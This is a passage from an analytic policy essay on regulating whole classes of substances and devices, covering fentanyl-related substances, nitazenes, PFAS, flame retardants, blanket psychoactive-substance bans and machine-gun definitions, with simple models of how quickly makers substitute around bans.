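Some arithmetic helps to explain why the speed of substitution matters so much. The model here is only an illustration. Suppose that officials need *R* months to list a product after it goes on sale, and that the next substitute appears *S* months after the listing. An unlisted version is then on sale for *R* out of every *R* + *S* months, a share of

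*R* / (*R* + *S*).

Suppose it takes 18 months to list a new product, roughly the League's minimum in the 1920s, and makers then need 3 months to find a substitute. An unlisted version is on sale for 18 of every 21 months, or 86 per cent of the time. If the next product takes ten years to arrive, as a new music format might, the share is 13 per cent.

Suppose a class-wide rule covers 90 per cent of the variants that would work. A maker who picks variants at random and spends 3 months on each needs ten attempts on average to find one outside the class. *S* rises to 30 months and the share falls to 18/48, or 38 per cent. To do as well with a list, officials would have to add each new product in under two months.

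That improvement depends heavily on how makers search:

| Rule and behaviour of makers | Average *S*, in months | Share of time an unlisted version is on sale |
|---|---|---|
| List; one maker starts looking after each listing | 3 | 86% |
| Class; one maker searches at random after each listing | 30 | 38% |
| Class; one maker searches at random from the day the last version goes on sale | 16 | 53% |
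| Class; ten makers search at random, separately, after each listing | 4.6 | 80% |
| Class; one maker reads the definition and goes straight to a gap | 3 | 86% |

The assumption of random search is the most doubtful. A legal definition is public, so a competent chemist can read it and work on the variants it leaves out. In 2024 the EUDA reported that substances "designed to evade generic definitions" were still appearing. If every maker could easily find variants outside the definition, a class that covered 90 per cent of the variants would work no better than a list. The number of makers matters nearly as much, because only one of them has to succeed. A class-wide rule should therefore do more against a handful of drug companies, as in 1930, than against hundreds of small laboratories.

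The model also assumes that makers wait for a listing before looking for a substitute. Paper makers did not wait, and neither did sellers of compounds related to HHC. When a replacement is ready on the day of the ban, *S* is zero under a list, and an unlisted version is always on sale. Long notice periods make this more likely, though lawful businesses need some notice to change what they sell.

The model also understates the value of class-wide rules, because it counts every substitute as equally good. The variants outside a well-drawn class may be weaker, more expensive or less popular, as the OXIZIDs seem to have been. A rule that leaves only poor substitutes on sale does some good, even if one is always available. On the other hand, the model leaves out makers who break the law. MDMB-4en-PINACA was already well known when the Dutch authorities seized it in 2024, and a wider definition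 would have made no difference to whoever was producing it.

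## Classes defined by chemical structure: fentanyl, PFAS and flame retardants

To cover future substitutes as well as current ones, a legislature can define a class by its molecular framework instead of naming each molecule, as Washington state did for bisphenols. The rule then covers any new substance built on that framework as soon as someone makes it. Laboratories can test for structure, so there should be few disputes about which substances belong to the class. It is harder to determine whether they all pose the same danger.

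### The fentanyl definition

Fentanyl, which doctors use for severe pain, is 50 to 100 times as potent as morphine. By 2017 traffickers were selling many slightly altered versions, or analogues. The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) needed more than a year to list each one, even by its emergency procedure, and more analogues appeared in the meantime. In February 2018 it issued an emergency order placing "fentanyl-related substances" as a class in Schedule I, the strictest of the five American drug schedules. Schedule I is for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use.

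The order, which Lampe and Sacco (2023) reproduce in *Comparison of Proposed Legislation Concerning Fentanyl-Related Substances*, lists five kinds of change to the fentanyl molecule. A substance belongs to the class if it differs from fentanyl by one or more of those changes, regardless of whether anyone has ever made it or what it does to the body. Fentanyl itself stays in Schedule II because hospitals need it, and analogues that the DEA has scheduled by name keep their existing schedules.

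The class is large because the choices multiply. If a chemist had thirty choices for each of the five kinds of change, including no change, there would be 30⁵ combinations, or 24.3 million. Official estimates vary with what is counted as a choice. *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), a review of the order three years in by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, puts the number of unidentified substances at "potentially thousands". Federal drug regulators later told the GAO that the number could be close to 24 million, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Two Year Emergency Order That Needed Seven Years and an Act* (2026). The DEA could never list so many one by one. Between 2020 and 2025 it took scheduling actions on 208 substances of all kinds, as High Times reports in *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork*.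 But hardly any of the millions will ever be made. From 2017 to 2019 forensic laboratories found 27 fentanyl-related substances in seized drugs.

The DEA based its definition of the fentanyl class on one that the United Kingdom had used since 1986. China adopted a class control in May 2019, after years of American lobbying. Its definition lists four kinds of change to the fentanyl molecule. US officials told GAO that the Chinese class is slightly broader than theirs and includes some precursors, the chemicals used to make the drug.

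American agencies disagreed about whether chemical structure alone should put a fentanyl-related substance in Schedule I. Health officials wanted the definition to require an opioid effect as well, so that harmless substances would be left out. Congress had done something similar in 2012, when it defined synthetic cannabinoids by five structural families plus activity at the cannabis receptor. The DEA objected that nobody would know whether a new substance was illegal until it had been tested. A purely structural rule does tell makers and police immediately whether a substance is illegal, but it will sometimes ban a harmless one.

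### Similar structures, different effects

A drug's structure is usually a good guide to its effect, but drugs with similar structures can have very different effects. Naloxone has the same basic skeleton as morphine and heroin, yet it blocks the receptors that they activate, and an injection can reverse a heroin overdose almost immediately. Naloxone is outside the fentanyl class, but a class defined around morphine in the same way could easily include it. Within the fentanyl family, carfentanil is about 100 times as potent as fentanyl, while benzylfentanyl and thenylfentanyl have no known potential for abuse. The DEA put those two in Schedule I in 1985 because of their structure and removed them a year later, and the 2018 definition excludes them.

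By March 2021 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had evaluated 15 members of the class and found that all 15 were opioids with a high potential for abuse. This is limited support for controlling the whole class, because the DEA had chosen the 15 from substances found in seized drugs, and dealers have little reason to sell inactive substances. Another GAO figure weakens the case for class-wide control. Of 31 analogues that the DEA has scheduled by name and that would otherwise fit the definition, five have medical uses, including remifentanil, a painkiller for surgery. That sample is also skewed, since it includes the analogues that drug companies thought worth developing. Nobody knows what share of the whole class is dangerous, but it is probably much lower than the share among substances that traffickers would choose to make.

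### Seven years of emergency

An emergency order can last two years and be extended for a third. To make a listing permanent, the DEA needs an evaluation from HHS that covers eight factors, including the substance's effects, its history of abuse and its risk to public health. The DEA asked for one for the entire class in February 2020. HHS had never assessed a class before and doubted that it could, because most of the members did not exist and so had no effects or history to study.

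Congress can schedule drugs without any evaluation, but for years it could not agree on terms for permanently scheduling fentanyl-related substances as a class. It extended the temporary scheduling order ten times, often in bills that funded the government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* (2025). One extension in March 2022 lasted four days. In July 2025, the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025), or HALT Fentanyl Act, made the scheduling permanent.

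The Act keeps the five kinds of change from the 2018 order. It also lets the attorney general publish a list of substances that fit the definition, but a substance that fits is illegal even if it is not listed. This is a sensible way to combine a list with a class, because the list gives people clear notice of the known drugs, and makers cannot evade the law simply by inventing one that is not listed.

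### Did the analogues become rarer?

Most of the fall in fentanyl analogue encounters that one of GAO's figures shows after the 2018 order came from a change in which drugs were counted. Police laboratories reported 7,058 encounters with unlisted analogues in 2016 and 2017, and 787 in 2018 and 2019, a fall of 89 per cent. But shortly before the order the DEA had listed 11 common analogues by name, and the later figure leaves them out. Laboratories reported those 11 drugs 5,065 times in 2018 and 2019. Including them brings the later total to 5,852 and reduces the fall to about 17 per cent.

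The number of new analogues is better evidence, because the relabelling does not affect it. The DEA identified 26 between January 2016 and January 2018, about one a month. In the two and a half years after the order it identified 12, about one every eleven weeks. These were also much less common, and laboratories reported acryl fentanyl, which appeared before the order, more than four times as often as all 12 combined. One would expect both changes if the order had removed the reward for inventing analogues.

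GAO did not try to establish what caused the drop in new analogues, and the class rule is not the only possible explanation. China's class control came fifteen months after the American order, and prices, police priorities and laboratory methods were also changing. Traffickers may also have lost interest in analogues because ordinary fentanyl had become easy to get. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that in 2018 deaths involving analogues fell while deaths involving fentanyl rose. The DEA thinks the class rule was the main reason for the drop, and the timing supports that view, but the agency was judging its own policy.

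Even if the rule worked as intended, it was aimed at a small part of the problem. The sentencing figures that the Congressional Research Service collected show how small:

| People sentenced in federal courts for trafficking | 2019 | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fentanyl | 895 | 1,023 | 3,639 |
| All fentanyl analogues | 126 | 122 | 348 |
| Fentanyl-related substances, controlled only as a class | 2 | 1 | not available |

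The years are fiscal years, and the third row is part of the second. Three people in two years is very few compared with 1,918 for fentanyl itself. This could mean that the class rule deterred people so well that nobody was left to prosecute, or that prosecutors did not need the rule. Some evidence supports the second explanation. In 2019, at least 143 of the 194 federal cases involving an analogue also involved another Schedule I drug, such as heroin, so prosecutors usually had another charge available. The rise in analogue sentences by 2024 is also hard to interpret, because the statistics do not separate the drugs listed by name from those covered only as a class.

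### The case against the penalties

Before 2018, prosecutors could charge someone over an unlisted analogue only under a 1986 law that required proof of similar structure and effect. They disliked this because expert witnesses disputed these points at each trial, and juries might reach different answers. Under the class rule, prosecutors only have to show that the substance fits the definition.

Civil rights groups and federal public defenders told GAO that this takes away a proper defence, because the accused can no longer argue that a substance is harmless once the law classes it as harmful. One group knew of at least three people charged with Schedule I offences over benzylfentanyl, which the DEA had cleared in 1986. Justice Department officials thought it unlikely that anyone would be prosecuted over an inactive substance, but they had no written procedure for preventing it.

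The penalties make such errors more serious. Trafficking 100 grams of a mixture that contains any detectable amount of a fentanyl analogue carries a minimum of ten years in prison, and 10 grams carries a minimum of five. For fentanyl itself, the thresholds are 400 and 40 grams. Someone who sells a mixture with a trace of an untested analogue can therefore receive a longer sentence than someone who sells the same weight of a fentanyl mixture, although the analogue may be weaker. The critics added that sellers often do not know what is in the mixture, and that the burden would fall heavily on Black and Hispanic defendants. In 2019, street-level dealers made up 45.5 per cent of offenders in analogue cases.

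In 2019, a working group of federal agencies that supported the class rule proposed a partial remedy, under which HHS could have a harmless member of the class removed on less evidence than usual and the DEA would have to act within 90 days. The SAFE Act, a rival to the HALT bill, included a similar fast route. Lampe and Sacco explain that it would also have exempted members of the class from the weight-based minimum sentences and let courts reduce the sentences of people convicted over a drug that later turned out to be less dangerous. Congress chose the HALT bill, which has none of these provisions and expressly applies the minimum sentences.

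I find the omission of a fast way out harder to defend than the class itself.

A class that covers millions of untested substances is bound to include some by mistake, and the usual procedure for correcting these errors is slow. Plaintiffs in a lawsuit over marijuana calculated that petitions to reclassify a drug take about nine years on average.

### The case about research

The class may include a medicine or an antidote, but researchers have to study its members to find it. Researchers complained that Schedule I makes this difficult. They need permission from their university, their state, the DEA and the Food and Drug Administration, which can take more than a year. A drug enters Schedule I because it has no known medical use, and being listed there discourages the research that might find one.

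The DEA replied that it had approved all 28 researchers who applied to study fentanyl-related substances, with a median federal review time of 56 days for complete applications. These figures leave out everyone who never applied, so they do not answer the complaint. One scientist told GAO that his institution was too small to manage the paperwork. Only nine of the 28 were new to Schedule I research, and many of the approved projects aimed to detect the drugs rather than find uses for them.

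Congress responded to these complaints in the HALT Act. A scientist who already has a licence for Schedule I or II research can start work on another Schedule I drug 30 days after notifying the DEA. If the scientist has no such licence, the DEA has 45 days to act on the notice. These shortcuts apply only to research that certain federal departments conduct or fund, or to drugs already cleared for human trials. Under more general provisions, colleagues can work under one researcher's licence, a single licence can cover several sites in the same city or county, and a licensed scientist can keep studying a drug that has just entered Schedule I while applying for permission.

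These changes apply to all Schedule I drugs, so scheduling fentanyl-related substances as a class also led to looser rules for research on other drugs, such as psychedelics. Putting the changes into practice has been slow. Representative Cohen's office released a letter to the attorney general and the DEA complaining of delay in the research regulations.

### Precursors and nitazenes

Traffickers could get around the class-wide control by selling ordinary fentanyl and hiding its production better, or by selling an opioid with a different core structure.

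The first was more important in the United States. Border officers seized fentanyl or its analogues arriving from China 352 times in fiscal 2018, but only 10 times in the first ten months of fiscal 2020. Over the same periods, seizures from Mexico rose from 220 to 669, and the monthly total from all countries rose by 39 per cent. Smugglers shifted from sending packages by post to using cars and pedestrians to cross the land border. US officials said that Mexican criminal groups were importing more precursors and making the fentanyl themselves.

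China's class control cannot explain all of this, because most of the fall in Chinese shipments came in the 16 months before the control took effect. Manufacturers may have anticipated it, and American inspectors were also getting better at screening the mail. The seizure records do not separate fentanyl from its analogues, and they show only what officers caught. Still, the class rule did not reduce the supply of fentanyl, which was already illegal to traffic. Substitution then moved up the supply chain to precursors. According to GAO, some suppliers now design precursors to avoid the lists of controlled chemicals.

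The second route led to nitazenes, a family of synthetic opioids that drug companies developed as painkillers and abandoned because they were too strong. Some are up to 500 times as potent as heroin. Their core structure differs from fentanyl's, so no fentanyl definition covers them, however many modifications it lists. The Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) notes the criticism that the class is too broad, because it may cover inactive substances, and also too narrow, because it misses dangerous opioids unrelated to fentanyl. A 2019 bill would have avoided the second problem by scheduling every drug that activates the main opioid receptor, including nitazenes, but it would have required testing each new drug's effect.

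Britain may have Europe's worst nitazene problem, and it has some of the best records of it. Government data linked nitazenes to 179 deaths in England from June 2023 to May 2024 (The Pharmaceutical Journal, *Nitazenes linked to 179 deaths in 12 months, government data show*, 2024). The National Crime Agency counted 333 deaths across the UK in 2024, and researchers think the true number is higher because nitazenes break down in blood samples. King's College London's announcement *UK's growing synthetic opioid problem* puts the possible undercount at a third. By March 2026 the agency was linking synthetic opioids, mainly nitazenes, to 1,000 deaths in two and a half years (The Independent, *The synthetic opioid linked to 1,000 UK deaths in just 2.5 years*, 2026).

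The British government controlled 14 nitazenes by name in March 2024 and the family by a structural definition in January 2025. China followed with its own class control in July 2025. The death figures do not show a fall after the British change. If the 1,000 deaths include the 333 from 2024, the remaining year and a half had about 440 deaths a year. This comparison is rough because the two counts may not cover quite the same drugs and better testing finds more cases.

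US senators introduced the *Nitazene Control Act* in October 2025, and members of the House proposed the *Strengthening Tools to Outlaw Poisonous Nitazenes Act* the following March. The Senate bill's sponsors want to stop traffickers from "making slight chemical changes to evade enforcement", according to *Gallego, McCormick Introduce Bill to Crack Down on Nitazene Trafficking*, from Senator Ruben Gallego's office. The bill's definition combines structure, opioid activity and named examples, according to Congress.wiki's *Nitazene Control Act* summary, so it is closer to what health officials had wanted for fentanyl.

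The fentanyl controls probably had more influence on which synthetic opioid filled the gap in supply than on whether one did. Nitazenes have spread mostly since China's 2019 rule, which is consistent with the controls causing their rise. But the Taliban's 2022 ban on opium poppies also threatened Europe's heroin supply, and dealers mix nitazenes into heroin. Another family may be next, as *Britain's War on Drugs* (Yates, 2026), a talk by a retired doctor who analyses drug deaths, reports that "orphines" have begun to appear alongside nitazenes. In the United States, GAO has reported rising deaths from fentanyl mixed with veterinary tranquillisers, which are not opioids and do not respond to naloxone.

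### PFAS

Makers of industrial chemicals usually obey the law and sell to customers who want a particular property, such as the ability to repel both water and grease. Per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS) provide this property in coatings. Their carbon-fluorine bonds are so strong that the substances, or the products of their partial breakdown, persist in the environment for a very long time. When American manufacturers phased out PFOA, a PFAS associated with cancer, one of them replaced it with GenX, another PFAS, which damages the liver in animal tests. Substitutions like this persuaded many scientists and regulators to treat PFAS as a class.

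There is no agreed definition of PFAS. In 2018 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, listed 4,730 PFAS, generally requiring a chain of at least three fully fluorinated carbon atoms. Its 2021 definition requires only one such atom, which can be either of two common types. *Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances (PFAS) in PubChem* (Schymanski and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than seven million entries in a public chemical database fit the newer definition. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used a narrower definition, based on three structures, for a 2023 reporting rule.

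| Definition | What a molecule needs | Substances |
|---|---|---|
| OECD list, 2018 | Usually a chain of three fully fluorinated carbons | 4,730 |
| OECD, 2021 | One fully fluorinated carbon of two common types | Over 7 million in PubChem |
| Proposed EU restriction, 2023 | The 2021 definition, minus a few groups that break down fully | Over 10,000 |
| EPA reporting rule, 2023 | Any of three narrower structures | At least 1,462 |

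The numbers are not directly comparable, even though the OECD and EU definitions are almost the same. One figure includes every matching molecule in a database, while the other is closer to a count of known PFAS that might matter to a regulator. As with fentanyl, the largest number is a poor guide to how many products a rule would affect.

The choice of definition determines whether some substances count as PFAS. Fluoxetine, the antidepressant sold as Prozac, is a PFAS under the OECD's 2021 definition because it has one fully fluorinated carbon. Trifluoroacetic acid, a very persistent substance that some refrigerants turn into in the atmosphere, is a PFAS under the OECD's definition but not under the EPA's. The OECD warned that its term describes a substance's chemistry, not whether the substance is harmful. A legislature that borrows the definition still has to decide which PFAS to restrict.

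The fiercest dispute is over fluoropolymers, plastics such as the non-stick coating PTFE. Henry and colleagues (2018), many of whom worked for companies that make or use these plastics, argued in *A Critical Review of the Application of Polymer of Low Concern* that the molecules are too large to enter living cells and do not dissolve in water. Lohmann and colleagues (2020) replied in *Are Fluoropolymers Really of Low Concern* that factories release other PFAS when making fluoropolymers, and that disposal can cause more pollution. Both arguments can be correct, since a frying pan may be harmless to its owner even though the factory that made its coating polluted a river. Counting the harm from manufacture and disposal, as well as from use, supports a wider class.

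### Essential uses

Because PFAS rules are so broad, their exemptions matter a great deal. One approach to exemptions comes from the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer. In 1992 its members agreed to allow a use as essential only if it was necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society and no acceptable alternative was available. Asthma inhalers qualified for years. Cousins and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to PFAS in *The Concept of Essential Use for Determining When Uses of PFASs Can Be Phased Out*. They sorted uses into three groups: those that are merely convenient, such as ski wax; those that matter but have substitutes; and those that are essential for now, such as some medical devices.

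An essential-use rule requires a manufacturer to show that society needs a substance, whereas a list requires a regulator to show that the substance is dangerous. But somebody must still judge thousands of uses, so the exemptions bring back the case-by-case work that regulating a whole class was meant to avoid. Maine ran into this problem after it passed a law in 2021 to ban PFAS in all new products from 2030, except for uses that the state found "currently unavoidable". In 2024 it postponed the general ban to 2032 and exempted whole categories, including medical devices, vehicles and semiconductors.

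In early 2023 Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden proposed that the EU restrict the making, sale and use of practically all PFAS. The ban would begin 18 months after the law took effect. Uses that lack good alternatives would get a further five or twelve years, and the active ingredients of medicines and pesticides would be exempt indefinitely. The public consultation drew more than 5,600 comments. In August 2025 the five countries published a revised proposal, in which they consider letting some industries keep using PFAS, including fluoropolymers, if those industries control their emissions.

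The EU's chemicals agency planned to finish its scientific opinions by the end of 2026. The European Commission must then draft the law and member states must vote on it, so in late 2026 the general restriction is still only a proposal. Meanwhile, the EU has acted on individual uses, and in October 2025 it adopted a restriction on all PFAS in firefighting foams. These foams release the chemicals straight into soil and water, and alternatives exist. The rule was much easier to agree on because it covers only one type of product, though it applies to the whole chemical class.

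### Flame retardants

A scientific panel has examined how broadly to define one chemical class, organohalogen flame retardants. These are carbon-based chemicals containing a halogen such as bromine or chlorine, and manufacturers add them to foam and plastic to slow the spread of fire. As manufacturers withdrew some of them over health concerns, they replaced them with others in the class. In 2015 a coalition of health, consumer and firefighters' groups asked the US Consumer Product Safety Commission to ban them as a class in children's products, furniture, mattresses and the casings of electronics. The request covered only chemicals that are mixed into a material without bonding to it and can therefore escape into household dust.

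The commission asked the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, how to assess the hazards of such a class. Their report, *A Class Approach to Hazard Assessment of Organohalogen Flame Retardants* (2019), concluded that the chemicals could not be treated as a single class, because the 161 in the committee's inventory differed too much in structure, physical properties and likely effects on living things. The committee used the same three criteria to sort them into 14 subclasses. Toxicologists could then use the well-studied members of a subclass to judge those with little or no data. Where the data within a subclass conflicted, they would have to explain the conflict or divide the subclass further.

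The committee regarded assessment by subclass as a class approach too, although opponents of class-wide control often cite only the first half of its finding. Assessing by subclass requires 14 assessments instead of 161, and a new chemical that fits an existing subclass does not have to be assessed from scratch.

A little algebra shows why dividing a class can help. Suppose that a share *p* of the members that companies would actually sell is dangerous, that controlling a dangerous member prevents harm worth *H*, and that controlling a harmless one costs *B* in lost benefits. Controlling the whole class does more good than harm if *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, which means that

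*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*).

If controlling a harmless substance does half as much damage as missing a dangerous one, controlling the whole class is worthwhile only when *p*, the share of its members that are dangerous, exceeds one third. If the class consists of two equal subclasses, in which 90 per cent and 10 per cent of members are dangerous, the average is 50 per cent. Controlling everything is then better than controlling nothing, but controlling only the first subclass is better still. Narrowing the class helps when the regulator can tell the subclasses apart, but stops helping when they become so small that makers can easily move from one to the next.

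The formula also explains why how broad a class should be differs between cases. Few people lose anything when the law bans street dealers from selling an untested opioid, so *B* is low as long as researchers can still work with it, though long prison sentences raise *B* again. Nearly all PFAS persist in the environment or break down into something that does, so *p* is close to one if the danger is persistence itself. If the danger is toxicity, *p* is unknown for most of them. *B* is small for ski wax and very large for some medical devices, which is why so much of the argument over PFAS is about particular uses.

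The EU considered how the chemicals were used when it banned halogenated flame retardants from the casings and stands of electronic displays in 2021. It did not wait for evidence on each subclass. A television casing can meet fire-safety standards without these chemicals, and manufacturers can switch to phosphorus-based flame retardants, some of which have health risks of their own.

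## Classes defined by effect or function: psychoactive drugs and rapid-fire guns

A rule covering every drug with fentanyl's effect would have covered nitazenes. A rule based on what a product does should still work when people change how they make it, because a version without the banned effect is usually useless to customers too.

The drawback of defining a class by its effect is that somebody has to prove the effect, as the DEA objected over fentanyl. Criminal courts also require fair notice, meaning people must be able to work out beforehand what the law forbids. A phrase such as "anything with a similar effect" gives much less notice than a list of names. American judges can strike down a criminal statute that is too vague for an ordinary person to understand, and under the rule of lenity they resolve serious doubts about a statute's meaning in the defendant's favour.

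### The Analogue Act

The Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986, which American prosecutors disliked using against fentanyl analogues, combines a test of structure with a test of effect. An analogue must have a chemical structure "substantially similar" to that of a drug in Schedule I or II. It must also have a similar or stronger stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect, or the seller must claim or intend that it does. Courts treat an analogue as a Schedule I drug if the seller intends people to consume it.

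Most courts read the Act as requiring both a similar chemical structure and a similar effect. But its wording joins the tests with "or", so a similar effect alone would be enough on a literal reading, and caffeine might qualify. The Supreme Court has assumed, without deciding, that prosecutors must prove both.

Chemists have no agreed measure of when two structures are substantially similar. In 1992 a federal judge in Colorado threw out charges over a stimulant called AET because scientists could not agree on whether it resembled the listed drugs, or even on how to decide. A test of effect can also miss some new drugs if it compares them with the old ones. The Congressional Research Service's *An Expiration Date for Temporary Control of Fentanyl Analogues* (2024) notes that some synthetic drugs may fall outside the Act because their effects are unpredictable or combine those of several kinds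 of drug.

The leading case on fair notice under the Act is *McFadden v. United States* (2015, reproduced by FindLaw). Stephen McFadden supplied a video shop in Charlottesville, Virginia, with "bath salts", powders with effects like those of cocaine. He gave them names such as "Speed" and "The New Up" and compared them to crystal meth, but he often labelled them "not for human consumption", a phrase he took from the Act. At his trial he said he had not known the law covered the powders. The judge told the jurors they only had to find that he knowingly sold a substance with effects like those of a controlled drug and intended people to consume it.

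The Supreme Court unanimously held that this was not enough, because the government must prove that a seller knew he was dealing in a controlled substance. Prosecutors can show that the seller knew the law controlled the drug, even if he did not know which drug it was. Alternatively, they can show that he knew the features that make it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the Analogue Act. McFadden had also argued that the Act would be unconstitutionally vague unless the Court adopted his stricter reading. The Court replied that the statute was clear, and that requiring proof of knowledge reduces the danger of vagueness in any case.

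Chief Justice Roberts agreed with the result but thought that knowing a drug's identity should not always be enough. He asked readers which of two cough suppressants, dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, is a controlled substance. The answer is hydrocodone, but someone could know exactly which drug he was selling without knowing whether it was controlled.

JURIST's *Supreme Court rules prosecutors must prove dealers knew synthetic drugs were illegal* (2015) suggested that the ruling could make dealers harder to convict. It probably did, but juries may infer knowledge from a seller's behaviour, such as hiding his business from the police. The requirement mainly protects people who sold something in honest ignorance, and they need that protection more under a law with such an uncertain boundary than under a list of banned drugs.

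### Blanket bans in Ireland and the UK

Ireland dropped the comparison with listed drugs. Its Criminal Justice (Psychoactive Substances) Act of 2010 made it a crime to sell almost any substance for human consumption if it could significantly alter a person's thinking, mood, perception or behaviour. About a hundred "head shops", which sell pipes and other drug equipment, had been selling legal highs, and within months nearly all had closed or stopped selling them. This cannot be attributed entirely to the blanket ban, because the government had banned some 200 substances by name three months earlier. A national survey found that past-year use of these drugs fell from 3.5 per cent in 2010–11 to 0.8 per cent in 2014–15. But the police obtained only a handful of convictions in the first five years, because they struggled to get scientific proof that a drug was psychoactive.

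The UK followed with the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016. It bans the production, import and supply of any substance that affects mental functioning or emotional state "by stimulating or depressing the person's central nervous system". This definition covers coffee and beer, so the Act exempts caffeine, alcohol, nicotine, food and medicines. It also leaves out drugs that the older Misuse of Drugs Act controls by name or chemical family, usually with heavier penalties. Possessing a substance that only the 2016 Act covers is legal, except in prisons and other places of custody.

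One aim of the ban was to end the game of "cat and mouse" between chemists and lawmakers, according to the Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018). To prove that a seized drug is psychoactive, a forensic laboratory first matches it to a reference sample. Government scientists then give evidence from laboratory tests of that compound. If nobody has tested it, the police must commission the tests before deciding whether to prosecute. The ban covers a new drug from the day someone makes it, but prosecutors depend on a growing list of compounds that scientists have already tested.

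The open trade collapsed. Six months after the Act began, police forces reported that 31 head shops had shut and 332 retailers no longer sold the drugs. The government had already reported the same figure of 332 three months earlier, in *Headshops closed and offenders arrested after 'legal highs' ban* (2016), so most shops evidently stopped selling them at once. Of 104 British websites, 68 closed or stopped selling when the Act came in, and 17 said they were moving to other EU countries. Three of the remaining 19 were still active in August 2017.

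The Home Office's other figures are more mixed:

| New psychoactive substances | Before the Act | After the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Users aged 16 to 59, England and Wales | 244,000 (2015/16) | 121,000 (2017/18) |
| Users aged 16 to 24, England and Wales | 162,000 (2015/16) | 70,000 (2017/18) |
| Adults in treatment in prisons and other secure settings, England | 3,609 (2015/16) | 4,816 (2016/17) |
| Deaths, England and Wales, year to April | 42 (2016) | 30 (2017) |
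| Deaths, Scotland, year to April | 125 (2016) | 304 (2017) |
| Substances new to the UK | 8 (2015/16) | 8 (2016/17) |

The Act probably caused much of the fall in the general population's use of the new drugs, since overall drug use did not fall. It seems to have worked by making the new drugs scarcer and more expensive rather than by making people less willing to break the law. Among people who also took other illegal drugs, the share using the new drugs fell from 7.7 to 3.5 per cent, while among everyone else it stayed at 0.1 per cent. One Scottish drugs charity reported that the price of a gram of stimulants had risen from £10 to £30 in three years.

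The deaths are harder to interpret. The English and Welsh numbers are too small to show a trend. Most of the Scottish increase involved etizolam, a sedative, and most of the people who died had also taken other drugs, such as heroin. The Act covered etizolam from the start but did not stop them from getting it. Street dealers took over much of the trade from the shops, and use remained high in prisons.

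The Home Office concluded in its review that the Act had achieved most of its main aims. In *Psychoactive substances act* (2018), the campaign group Transform read the same review as an admission of "extensive failure". The Home Office has the better case on shops and casual users, and Transform has the better case on prisoners and on whether the Act stopped chemists from inventing drugs to get round the law. New substances kept appearing, and the Home Office suggests that chemists still had a reason to invent them, which was to avoid the heavier penalties of the Misuse of Drugs Act. A blanket ban cannot remove that incentive while a list with heavier penalties stays in force. Chemists were also designing drugs to escape other countries' lists.

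Prosecutors brought 272 cases under the Act and won 183 convictions, counting England and Wales to the end of 2017 and Scotland for a few months longer. In 2017, England and Wales had 215 prosecutions under the Act, against roughly 42,000 under the Misuse of Drugs Act. The small number does not necessarily mean that the Act failed, because shopkeepers obeyed it without being taken to court. A shopkeeper with premises and a reputation will avoid products that might be illegal, whereas a street dealer who already sells heroin has little reason to care whether the Act covers them.

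### Poppers and nitrous oxide

Poppers, or alkyl nitrites, tested the definition in Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act. They are liquids whose vapour widens the blood vessels and gives a brief rush. They are popular with gay men, and a Conservative MP told the House of Commons that he used them. In March 2016 the government's drug advisers concluded that the Act did not cover poppers, because they act on the blood vessels and affect the brain only indirectly. Ministers accepted this, so shops went on selling them.

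Nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, is an anaesthetic that also comes in small canisters for whipping cream. Some defendants argued that it was a medicine and therefore exempt. In *R v Chapman* (2017), the Court of Appeal held that canisters are not medicines if they were not made for medical use and the seller supplies them purely for recreational use. Other defendants argued that the gas was not psychoactive within the meaning of the Act, but lost in *R v Rochester* (2018). The court also rejected the distinction between direct and indirect effects, and this ruling put the legality of poppers in doubt again.

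These judges read the Act broadly, so Parliament did not have to amend it for each new defence. But their rulings did not reduce the use of nitrous oxide. In both 2013/14 and 2017/18, about 2.3 per cent of people aged 16 to 59 had used it in the past year. In November 2023 the government added the gas to the Misuse of Drugs Act by name, mainly to criminalise possessing it for a high. The blanket ban already covered supply, so the listing mainly added penalties.

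### New Zealand's approval scheme

New Zealand's Psychoactive Substances Act of 2013 also began with a general ban, but it let makers sell a product if they showed that it posed no more than a low risk of harm. This put the burden of proof on the maker, as essential-use rules do for PFAS. A maker who could satisfy the regulator would have been able to sell legally and would have had no need to evade the ban.

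While officials worked out the details, they gave interim approval to fewer than 50 products. Fewer than 200 licensed shops could sell them, whereas several thousand shops had sold such drugs before. This concentrated customers outside a few shops, and residents complained about disorder and addiction. In May 2014 Parliament cancelled the interim approvals. After a campaign against testing recreational drugs on animals, it also barred the regulator from accepting animal tests as evidence that a product was safe. Makers had no other accepted way to show low risk, and the regulator approved no products over the next decade.

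The scheme had in effect become a blanket ban. Synthetic cannabinoids stayed on the illegal market, and coroners linked them to dozens of deaths in 2017 and 2018. Approving safer products was never properly tried, because Parliament ruled out the evidence that makers needed before anyone had completed an application. Still, an approval scheme needs a test that a good product can pass, and politicians willing to defend the products that pass.

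### Machine guns and the bump stock

A gun's function should be easier to define than a drug's effect, since anyone can watch a gun fire. The US National Firearms Act of 1934 defines a machine gun as a weapon that shoots more than one shot automatically "by a single function of the trigger". Congress had gangsters' submachine guns in mind, but it described a function so that the law would cover guns with different mechanisms. A semi-automatic rifle loads the next round by itself, but the shooter must work the trigger for each shot.

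For decades the legal definition of a machine gun covered many kinds of home-made devices. In 2003 a federal appeals court held that a rifle became a machine gun when its owner fitted a motorised fishing reel that worked the trigger repeatedly at the flick of a switch. In 2017 the federal firearms agency, ATF, reached the same conclusion about a glove with a motor-driven piston.

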